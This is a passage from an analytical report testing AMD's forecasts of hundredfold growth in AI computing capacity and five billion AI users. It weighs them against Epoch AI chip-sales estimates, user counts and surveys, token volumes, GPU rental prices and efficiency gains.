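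AMD's figures for 2022 and 2025 don't seem to use the same measure. The 2022 figure fits 8-bit speeds without sparsity, while the 2025 figure can be reached only by counting 4-bit speeds with sparsity. If the world had one zettaflop in 2022 and 40 in 2025, both at 8 bits, capacity grew fortyfold, or 3.4 times a year. If the 2022 stock was only the 0.56 zettaflops that Epoch AI lists, growth was still only about 70-fold. AMD's claim of hundredfold growth therefore looks inflated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5.

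The mismatch may not be deliberate. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its highest advertised floating-point speed is 624 teraflops, at 16 bits with sparsity. That happens to equal its speed for 8-bit whole numbers, which Epoch AI uses. This is only a guess, but adding up each chip's highest advertised floating-point speed would reproduce both figures, giving around one zettaflop for 2022 and roughly 100 for 2025.

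### How fast capacity is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It also applied that rate to the world's total capacity. By October its estimate for quarterly sales was 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The main difference is that the January estimate covers 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

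Yearly totals from the January table show that growth slowed in 2025. The companies sold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2023, more than four times the incomplete figure for 2022, and 5.3 million in 2024, about four times the 2023 figure. New capacity in 2025 was only 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Part of the jump into 2024 comes from missing data, because the database has no sales by AMD, Amazon or Huawei before that year. Epoch AI says that these companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024 and that the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal. But in its table they account for about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, much of it Amazon chips. Counting only Nvidia and Google, growth from 2023 to 2024 was about 3.1-fold, compared with 4.1-fold for the whole table. The estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year is therefore probably somewhat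 too high, and 2.5-fold is the better figure to compare with AMD's forecast.

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown could reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

Buyers get most of their extra performance per dollar from new generations of chips. From 2023 to mid-2024, a dollar spent on AI chips bought only about 6% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over. The growth rate of computing capacity since 2024 includes that jump, so it will last only if Rubin and its successors bring similar jumps or buyers make up the difference by spending more.

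The most recent data show continued growth. Li found 2.6-fold yearly growth, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about two and a half times the January table's figure for the third quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI's latest reported world total is for the end of 2025. *What you need to know about AI chips*, which Epoch AI updated on 18 November 2026, also stops at late 2025. (It gives a total of 20 million too, but counts chips of all speeds rather than H100-equivalents. The two totals are close because the average chip in the database is about as fast as an H100.) If the companies sell 2.5 times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the total will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At 8 bits that is 106 zettaflops, so by this measure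 the world will reach AMD's 2025 figure about a year late.

### A projection to 2030

The total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold every year, companies will add 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027, 208 million in 2028, 521 million in 2029 and 1.3 billion in 2030. The total would then be about 2.2 billion, or 108 times the total at the end of 2025.

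The world's AI computing capacity would grow a hundredfold, as AMD forecasts, if the present trend held for five more years. The forecast leaves almost no room for growth to slow, as the table shows. Chip retirements would lower the totals a little.

| Yearly growth in new capacity | Total at the end of 2030, relative to 2025 | Total at 8 bits (yottaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 14 times | 0.6 |
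| 2 times | 42 times | 1.7 |
| 2.5 times | 108 times | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 9.6 |
| 3.3 times | 374 times | 14.8 |

For the hundredfold increase, annual additions must grow at least 2.45-fold each year. If they double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the total ends up less than half as large. A gradual slowdown would also fall short. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and the growth factor then shrinks by a tenth each year, to about 1.6 in 2030, the total ends up at 51 times that of 2025.

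The last column shows why AMD's two figures, a hundredfold increase and 10 yottaflops, may not match. A 108-fold increase from 40 zettaflops gives only 4.3 yottaflops. Reaching 10 at 8 bits would take about five billion H100-equivalents, one for each of Su's five billion users, and additions to capacity would have to triple every year. That is faster than the growth since 2024, though slower than the rate Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. The present trend will produce 10 yottaflops in 2031 if AMD counts as generously then as it seems to have done in 2025, but less than half of that if it counts at 8 bits.

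If the computing capacity sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would sell almost 100 times as much in 2030 as they did in 2025. Chips are getting cheaper per operation, but not nearly fast enough for this to happen without much more spending, and Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in spending isn't guaranteed after 2026.

Sales data may not soon show whether yearly additions to computing capacity are growing 2.5-fold a year or only doubling. By the end of 2027, the world would have about 137 million H100-equivalents at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one. AI 2027 also projected 100 million for that year. The two totals differ by a factor of less than 1.4, which is within the error of many of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips. By the end of 2028, they would differ by a factor of about 1.7, which would be much easier to see.

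## What user counts and surveys show about five billion users

Su's three user figures (a million, over a billion and over five billion) don't all measure the same thing. The million matches a December 2022 announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days of its launch. That figure counts everyone who had tried one product, including people who never came back. The billion of January 2026 must cover several products, because ChatGPT alone had not reached a billion users by then. In the keynote, Su didn't specify a counting period for the billion or the five billion, though AMD's slide labels the five billion "daily". TWICE's *CES 2026*, a trade magazine's summary, gives "up to" five billion active users within five years. The period affects the computing forecast, because five billion monthly users would need far less computing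 than five billion daily users.

### Company counts

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land, and was close to a billion by the end of July. It had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025, as Hess (2026) noted in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. In early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry put the figure at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, in an interview summarized in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Growth from February to November was equivalent to about 50% a year.

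Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year to pass one billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is growth of about 54%. The app had passed the mark by 11 August, but Google did not give an exact number, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). Chief executive Sundar Pichai was still citing a billion in late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), so nobody outside Google can tell how fast the app grew between August and October.

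The table also includes AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers like a chatbot, with a figure from Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. The Meta AI figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The Chinese figures are estimates by the analytics firm QuestMobile. They are over a year old and probably too low now.

| Service | Users | Period | Date of count |
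|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | November 2026 |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| AI Mode in Google Search | Over 1 billion | Month | July 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 172 million | Month | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek app | 145 million | Month | September 2025 |

These figures add up to about 4.5 billion, close to Su's five billion, but that total can count the same person more than once. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work, Gemini on a phone and AI Mode when searching would be counted three times. People also move between services. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026 while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Some of Gemini's new users had probably used ChatGPT first.

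Some of these counts include people who never set out to use AI. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people can start using it from the ordinary search bar. Google's AI users are getting harder to separate from its search users. Haynes (2026) argues in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, the AI summaries above search results and traditional search are becoming one product. If that continues, everyone who uses Google will soon count as a user of its AI.

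### Population estimates

Another approach is to estimate what share of the world's people use AI at all, which counts each person once. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It uses data that its software sends back from people's devices, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the second-quarter figures in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft calls richer countries the Global North and poorer ones the Global South.

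| Period | World | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's estimates come to about 870 million users for late 2025 and about a billion for spring 2026. Su's "more than a billion" in January looks a little high by this measure, but Microsoft leaves out children and people over 64, so her figure is reasonable if it means monthly users. In her Shanghai speech, Su seemed to use it as a daily count, which is much less reasonable because Microsoft found fewer than a billion people using AI even once in the second half of 2025.

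Microsoft's estimate and OpenAI's count are hard to reconcile. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI counted between 900 million and a billion weekly ChatGPT users, while Microsoft estimated that about a billion people used any AI product over three months. Both can be right only if nearly everyone who uses AI uses ChatGPT every week. OpenAI may be counting some people more than once, since one person can have several accounts. Microsoft is probably also missing people. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that the estimate covers only selected sites and apps, leaves out AI built into other software, and has limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

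China alone could explain much of the gap. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, put the country's generative AI users at 515 million in June 2025, over a third of the population. Italy, at 27.8%, was last among the 25 leading economies that Microsoft listed for the second half of 2025. China was not on that list, so Microsoft's figure for China can be at most 27.8% of the roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, or about 270 million. The Chinese surveys include other age groups, but those are unlikely to account for the difference of at least 245 million.

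Microsoft's estimates fit better with surveys in rich countries. In the summer of 2025, the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and found that 34% had used a standalone AI tool in the past week, up from 18% a year earlier. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 average about 32% across those countries, excluding Argentina. The two figures are less comparable than they seem, because Microsoft measures use over a period longer than a week and people who answer online surveys probably use the internet more than most.

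The results also depend on how the question is worded. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 American adults in early 2025, 34% said they had ever used ChatGPT. Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of Americans were using AI products of any kind later that year. In the Reuters Institute survey, 61% had used an AI tool at some point, but almost half of them had not used one in the past week. A forecast of people who have tried AI would be much easier to meet than a forecast of weekly users.

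### What five billion would take

The world will have about 8.6 billion people in 2030, so five billion would be 58% of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that tracks internet access, estimated that six billion people were online in 2025. Five billion is 83% of that. If another 200 million people come online each year, about as many as in 2025, the share will fall to around 70% by 2030. Five billion daily users would be much more unusual. Meta reported that 3.54 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September 2025, two decades after Facebook's launch.

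Going from one billion to five billion users in five years requires growth of 38% a year. ChatGPT and the Gemini app are both growing faster than that, but Microsoft's estimate of the share of the world's working-age people who use AI is rising by only about 21% a year, or a little over three percentage points. If that share kept growing by 21% a year, there would be about 2.5 billion working-age users in January 2031. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, there would be about 1.9 billion. Including other age groups and the Chinese users missing from the estimate might raise the higher figure to a bit over three billion.

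The companies' own growth rates can't last, because a service eventually runs out of people to sign up. At 50% a year, ChatGPT's weekly users would pass six billion by the end of 2030, about as many people as are online today. Some of ChatGPT's and Gemini's growth also comes from people who already use another AI service. Microsoft's estimate avoids that double counting, so its growth rate is the better guide, even though its estimate of how many people use AI is probably too low.

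Whether the internet took decades to reach a billion users, as Su said, depends on the starting date. By the ITU's count, it reached a billion in about 2005. That was 36 years after engineers connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and 22 years after that network adopted the internet's present protocols. But it was 14 years after the World Wide Web opened to the public. Su counted AI's growth from its first hugely popular product. The internet's equivalent is probably Mosaic, a web browser released in 1993, 12 years before the internet reached a billion users.

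AI was still much quicker, at about three years. It was also easier to adopt, because ChatGPT's users already had the phones and connections they needed, while the internet's early users had to buy computers and wait for lines. Facebook is a fairer comparison because it also ran on equipment that people owned. It took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years, which fits if the count starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.) Facebook's billion was monthly, so ChatGPT's weekly billion is more impressive.

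Su forecasts that AI will grow from one billion to five billion users, a step that both of the technologies she compared it to took slowly. The internet took about 16 years, reaching five billion users in 2021 or 2022. Mobile subscriptions took only about eight years, from 2002 to 2010, but many people had more than one. The industry association GSMA, which counted people instead, put the five-billionth mobile user in 2017, about 14 years after the first billion. The number of internet and mobile users therefore grew by 10 to 12% a year, compared with the 38% that AI needs to meet Su's forecast.

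### Phones, search and the people still offline

AI use could grow faster than those rates because AI can reach people through a software update. Google said in July 2025 that two billion people a month were seeing its AI summaries in search results. If seeing a summary makes someone an active user, AI already had well over Su's one billion active users before her speech. Billions more people could become users as phone makers build assistants into ordinary phones.

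Better models can also speed up adoption abruptly. In South Korea, the share of working-age people using AI rose from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft links part of that rise to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which was substantially better in Korean. AI use in Japan, where models have also improved a lot in the local language, grew by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Speech makes AI usable for people who find typing or reading difficult, and ChatGPT's voice mode has 250 million weekly users, according to ClawBeat.

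The main obstacle is that most of the new users would have to come from poorer countries. Microsoft's figures imply that about 80% of people live in the Global South, where 65.7% are online, compared with 90.1% in the North. If everyone now online in the North used AI, that would be about 1.5 billion users. The other 3.5 billion would have to come from the South, where about four in five people now online would need to use AI, compared with about one in four today.

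Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) emphasizes the gap between North and South, which is growing in percentage points. Microsoft says adoption by that measure grew more than twice as fast in the North in early 2026. But relative growth is the relevant measure for a forecast of fivefold growth, and those rates were closer, at 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South.

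Internet access accounts for roughly half the present gap. Dividing Microsoft's AI shares by the shares of people online suggests that 32% of internet users in the North and 25% in the South use AI. This estimate is rough because Microsoft already uses internet access to calculate the AI shares, and it gives countries with too little data their region's average. That affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The data are therefore weakest in one of the regions where AI use would have to grow most for the forecast to come true.

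More connections alone won't be enough. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also points to unreliable electricity, weak skills and a lack of data. It recommends that developing economies adapt cheap, task-specific AI to local languages instead of building the largest models. Such systems could bring in many users while needing very little computing.

The basic versions of the main chatbots are free, so price matters less to users than to the companies. Of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, just over 100 million, or about one in twelve, pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Their subscriptions, along with advertising and sales to businesses, have to cover the cost of serving everyone else. OpenAI can afford to give a free user a few answers a day, but it can hardly afford to give them an agent that runs for hours.

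Five billion monthly users by 2031 looks achievable if the count includes AI inside search engines and phones. Five billion weekly chatbot users would require much faster growth than Microsoft measures, and daily use by that many people is very unlikely.

### Computing per user

The easiest version of the user forecast to meet also adds the least to demand for chips. Su's figures imply a twentyfold rise in computing per user, from about 100 teraflops (a teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s) to 2,000. The number of users would grow by 38% a year and computing per user by 82%.

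Counting at 8 bits, as Epoch AI does, lowers both amounts but does not change the factor of twenty. But with 2.5 billion users instead of five billion, each would need 40 times as much computing as today for the total to reach 10 yottaflops.

At today's average of 100 teraflops per user, four billion new users would add 0.4 yottaflops, bringing the total for five billion people to half a yottaflop, or 5% of the forecast. The new users will probably need less than the average, because more of them will be on free services and in places with slow connections. Almost all of the growth would then have to come from people and businesses that already use AI, through uses such as the long-running agents that made Brockman wish for a GPU per person.

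Even today's 100 teraflops per user is far more than chatting requires. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 200 billion operations per token. If chips deliver a tenth of their peak speed, 100 teraflops produces 50 tokens a second, or about 4.3 million a day. At 250 tokens per answer, that is 17,000 answers a day for every user. Nobody reads that many, so most of the capacity must go to training and experiments, video, agents, and AI that businesses run in the background, or sit idle outside busy hours. None of these grows in proportion to the number of users.

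## What usage and rental prices show about demand

How much AI computing people use and what they pay for it are better evidence of demand than the number of users. User counts can't show whether the world wants a hundred times more AI computing.

"Demand" could mean what people would use if AI were free, what they buy at today's prices, or what companies and investors order in advance for customers they expect to have later. Brockman's wish for a GPU per person is about free use. Company budgets and AI developers' revenue measure purchases at today's prices. Token counts mix free use with purchases, because they include free chatbots and the AI summaries Google adds to search results. Chip sales mostly measure advance orders. Rental prices reflect both current purchases and advance orders, since a start-up that rents a thousand chips may be spending investors' money in the hope of finding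 customers.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% in each of 2024 and 2025, and that raw computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year. But these totals include research and training, which developers fund in the hope of later sales, so this spending can far exceed what customers buy.

### Token counts

Su said in January that the number of tokens had grown a hundredfold in two years. *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) traces the updated chart Su showed in July to the research firm Exponential View. The firm estimates that AI models worldwide read or wrote about 35 quadrillion tokens in February 2026 (a quadrillion is 10^15). A summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* (2026) puts the monthly volume at more than 30 quadrillion.

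Few companies publish their token totals, so any estimate of the world total is partly guesswork. Exponential View's total has been given as 35 quadrillion tokens a month, but Epoch AI quotes it as 40 quadrillion a quarter, which is less than half as much. The monthly figure is also hard to reconcile with Google's numbers, because Google would account for less than a tenth of it, yet Epoch AI thinks Google is probably the largest producer of tokens.

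Google's own counts are a better check on Su's claim. The newsletter Interconnects collected the figures up to April 2025, and the venture capitalist Tunguz collected the next two. The figure in the last row is converted from a rate of 1.2 billion tokens a second that Epoch AI quotes.

| Date | Tokens per month across Google's products |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 9.7 trillion |
| December 2024 | 90 trillion |
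| April 2025 | 480 trillion |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion |
| May 2026 | About 3,100 trillion |

The number of tokens Google processes grew 134-fold in the 18 months to October 2025, so a hundredfold rise worldwide in two years is plausible. Tunguz noticed in October that the monthly increase was far smaller than in early summer, but it then picked up again. Percentage growth has still slowed a lot, from about 50-fold in the year to April 2025 to about 6.5-fold in the following 13 months.

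Much of Google's growth probably came from showing AI summaries to people who were already searching. Those summaries use computing power, but readers don't pay for them. Token counts also give a token from a tiny model the same weight as one from a huge model that costs many times more to run. The counts are good evidence that use is growing quickly, but a poor guide to how many chips it needs.

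### Epoch AI's compute crunch analysis

In May 2026 Epoch AI examined whether the world's chips could keep up with the growth in tokens. It assumed that all the GB200 and GB300 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, were running Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

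A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. During decoding, it writes one token at a time, and the limit is memory speed.

A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading a model's 500 gigabytes of parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack repeats this for each output token, so generating 1,000 tokens takes about 870 milliseconds of reading, whether it serves one user or several hundred. If each request also has 8,000 input tokens, each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory time and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Operators can overlap the two kinds of work, so the slower one determines the total time. Memory is the limit until the rack has about 870 simultaneous users, and each user added up to that point raises its output. After that, arithmetic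 is the limit, and more users slow everyone down without raising output.

Epoch AI also accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. It then adjusted its estimates to fit 111 real test runs, and inferred that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The adjustment lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens a second.

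The table gives Epoch AI's results for all the racks together. The third column adds the input tokens, and the last compares that total with Exponential View's 35 quadrillion tokens a month (about 14 billion a second).

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Relative to world use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 12 times |
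| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 11 times |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion | 4 times |

By this measure, the racks could have handled all the world's tokens several times over. Epoch AI found less spare capacity, even though it used the lower estimate of world use, because it counted only the output tokens the racks could produce. World totals appear to include input tokens, which make up most of the traffic, so the third column is the fairer comparison.

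Epoch AI worried that token use was growing faster than capacity. It estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, use would catch up with capacity for the longest requests in about 17 months. But Google's latest token counts support growth of only about 5.6-fold a year, and at that rate catching up would take about three years.

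Epoch AI also estimated how much demand software engineers could create. It cited reports that some engineers at Apple may use up to $300 of tokens a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If the roughly 14 million engineers worldwide who use AI daily used it as heavily as these companies' staff, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For the longest requests, the racks could supply only 500 million.

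The upper figure overstates likely demand because it is based on Apple's spending limit rather than typical use. At $300 a day, 14 million engineers would spend more than $1 trillion over 250 working days. Exponential View expects the whole generative AI industry to take in about $175 billion in 2026.

Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for agents, whose requests tend to be long. It expected tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. It stressed that this was uncertain, because efficiency is improving quickly and nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models now in use are.

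A shortage can also start well before the racks reach the limits in the table. Developers use many of the chips for training, and operators need spare capacity for busy hours. The leading models may be much larger than Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was already reducing customers' quotas at peak times when Epoch AI published its analysis.

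### Rental prices

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour from cloud companies, including "neoclouds" that specialize in AI. When customers want more chips than the clouds can supply, rental prices go up. In October 2025, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By March 2026 it cost $2.35, or 38% more. Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

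A rise of that size is strong evidence of scarcity because the H100 was an old chip by then, and most people in the industry had expected its rent to fall as the much more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 chips of the H100's generation had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

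SemiAnalysis attributes the rush mainly to coding agents and to image and video generation. But rents would have risen somewhat even if demand had stayed level, because memory prices soared, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers as a result.

SemiAnalysis gets its prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. It has a commercial interest in the market because it sells price data and arranges some rentals, but its contract prices are more useful than advertised ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The choice of sellers can also move an average, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes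 newer hourly indexes that use weights to stop this from causing sudden jumps.

In March, SemiAnalysis thought rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. Rents rose until the autumn, then dropped sharply. The table shows transaction prices from the data company Ornn, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls.

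| Chip | Peak price per hour | Price around 23 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | About $14.30 in mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | About $9.95 on 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | About $7.80 on 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |

These prices are hard to compare with those in the H100 contracts. An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and that difference can't easily explain a rent more than twice as high. Ornn's index therefore probably covers a different kind of rental, such as short-term deals.

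The same report says that SpaceX, which took over the AI company xAI and rents out its chips, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. That is roughly what its largest customers pay, so small customers no longer pay extra just to get chips. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. They equal only about 4% of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and it may prefer newer chips. But SpaceX is offering the H200s for 2027 at about $5 an hour, well below the market price.

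Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were falling only for deployments of up to about 5,000 chips and were rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has a financial interest in saying this. But his claim is plausible, because large training runs and long agent sessions need closely linked chips, and small clusters are poor substitutes.

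Other reports also suggest spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported in December that brokers had seen start-ups quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. But only some rental prices are falling. In the week to 28 November, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

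The extreme shortage of early 2026 has eased, but a few weeks of lower prices don't show that demand is shrinking. Rents can fall because many new chips arrive at once, and they would have to fall over time for customers to afford a hundred times more computing. It would be a worrying sign for Su's forecast if rents kept falling while cloud companies also slowed their purchases of new chips.

### Training, inference and who uses the chips

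Su expects inference to make up about 60% of the AI accelerator market in 2026 and training the other 40%, Prickett Morgan reports. She estimates that inference's share was 40% in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates come from a company that sells accelerators, but Epoch AI reports a similar shift at OpenAI. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after using more of it for research and development the year before.

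Training can keep growing while its share falls. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and Su's percentages apply to it, new capacity for inference triples and new capacity for training doubles. The shift toward inference makes demand depend more on customers, because inference requires people to use the answers, while a developer can train a larger model before selling anything.

Epoch AI also estimated how much computing the five largest AI developers were using in December 2025. The ranges are wide. Google DeepMind's, for example, is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

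| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 |

The total is about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running, depending on how long new chips take to install. Some of the rest run other companies' language models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks, and models for images, biology and robots. Su's argument about chatbots and agents therefore covers only part of today's demand.

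OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. After five years they would have about 80% and could no longer grow much faster than the total.

### Token budgets and revenue

In the spring of 2026, some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, but that by summer companies were watching their costs. Uber set a limit of $1,500 per engineer per month, or $18,000 a year, about a fourteenth of Huang's figure. Even that amount puts Uber in the top tenth of 70,000 US businesses for AI spending per employee, according to The Business Engineer's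 *The Shape of The AI Economy*.

A journalist asked Su about token budgets at a press session in July. According to GamesBeat's *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*, she warned that anyone who predicts the size of a market is "probably not going to be right". She then said that AMD's largest customers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, plan several years ahead, and that "the more useful AI gets, the more you want to use it". She added that companies would optimize their spending but adoption would keep rising.

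The journalist asked Su about businesses that buy tokens, but she mostly pointed to the AI developers that buy chips. Those developers' plans are advance orders that depend on the same businesses being willing to pay later. Su also said companies now use AI more to create value than to cut costs. The distinction matters for demand because a company that buys AI to save money won't pay more for it than it saves. But The Business Engineer reports that when Exponential View studied what large US companies told investors up to early 2026, about seven in ten of their claims about AI's effects were still about costs.

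Developers' sales have also become weaker evidence of endless growth. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two months at one company is a short record, and some customers may have moved to rivals. But ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users over roughly the same period, so more use doesn't always raise revenue.

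Lower prices are part of the reason. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Fortune reports that Anthropic cut prices too, while some customers switched to cheaper, simpler models. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November, but the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending had risen 40% in October.

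Growth slowed from 40% a month to 8%, but 8% a month still comes to 2.5-fold a year, which happens to be the growth rate in Su's forecast. Growth of 40% a month would be almost 57-fold a year, and no industry of this size could keep that up. The falling average price doesn't fit Epoch AI's expectation that a crunch would make the largest models' tokens more expensive. But the average can fall just because customers choose smaller models, so the prices of the largest may have held up better.

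### Efficiency and total use

Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says the cost of inference at the same quality falls about 60-fold a year, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. At that rate, today's work would cost 1/3,600 as much in two years. If demand for AI stayed at its current level, most of the world's AI chips would soon be idle.

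Training is also becoming more efficient. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. About 29,000 H100s, equivalent to about 2.5% of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

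Kaplan's statement weakens Su's argument from the growing amount of computing used to train the leading models. If outsiders have overestimated the size of training runs, charts like hers may be too steep, and models can improve a lot without much larger runs. But developers may still need just as many chips. Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers use it to test ideas for better algorithms. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent most of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments, not on final training runs.

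A common response to worries that efficiency will reduce demand for computing is that people find more uses for it as it gets cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865. More efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using in more places.

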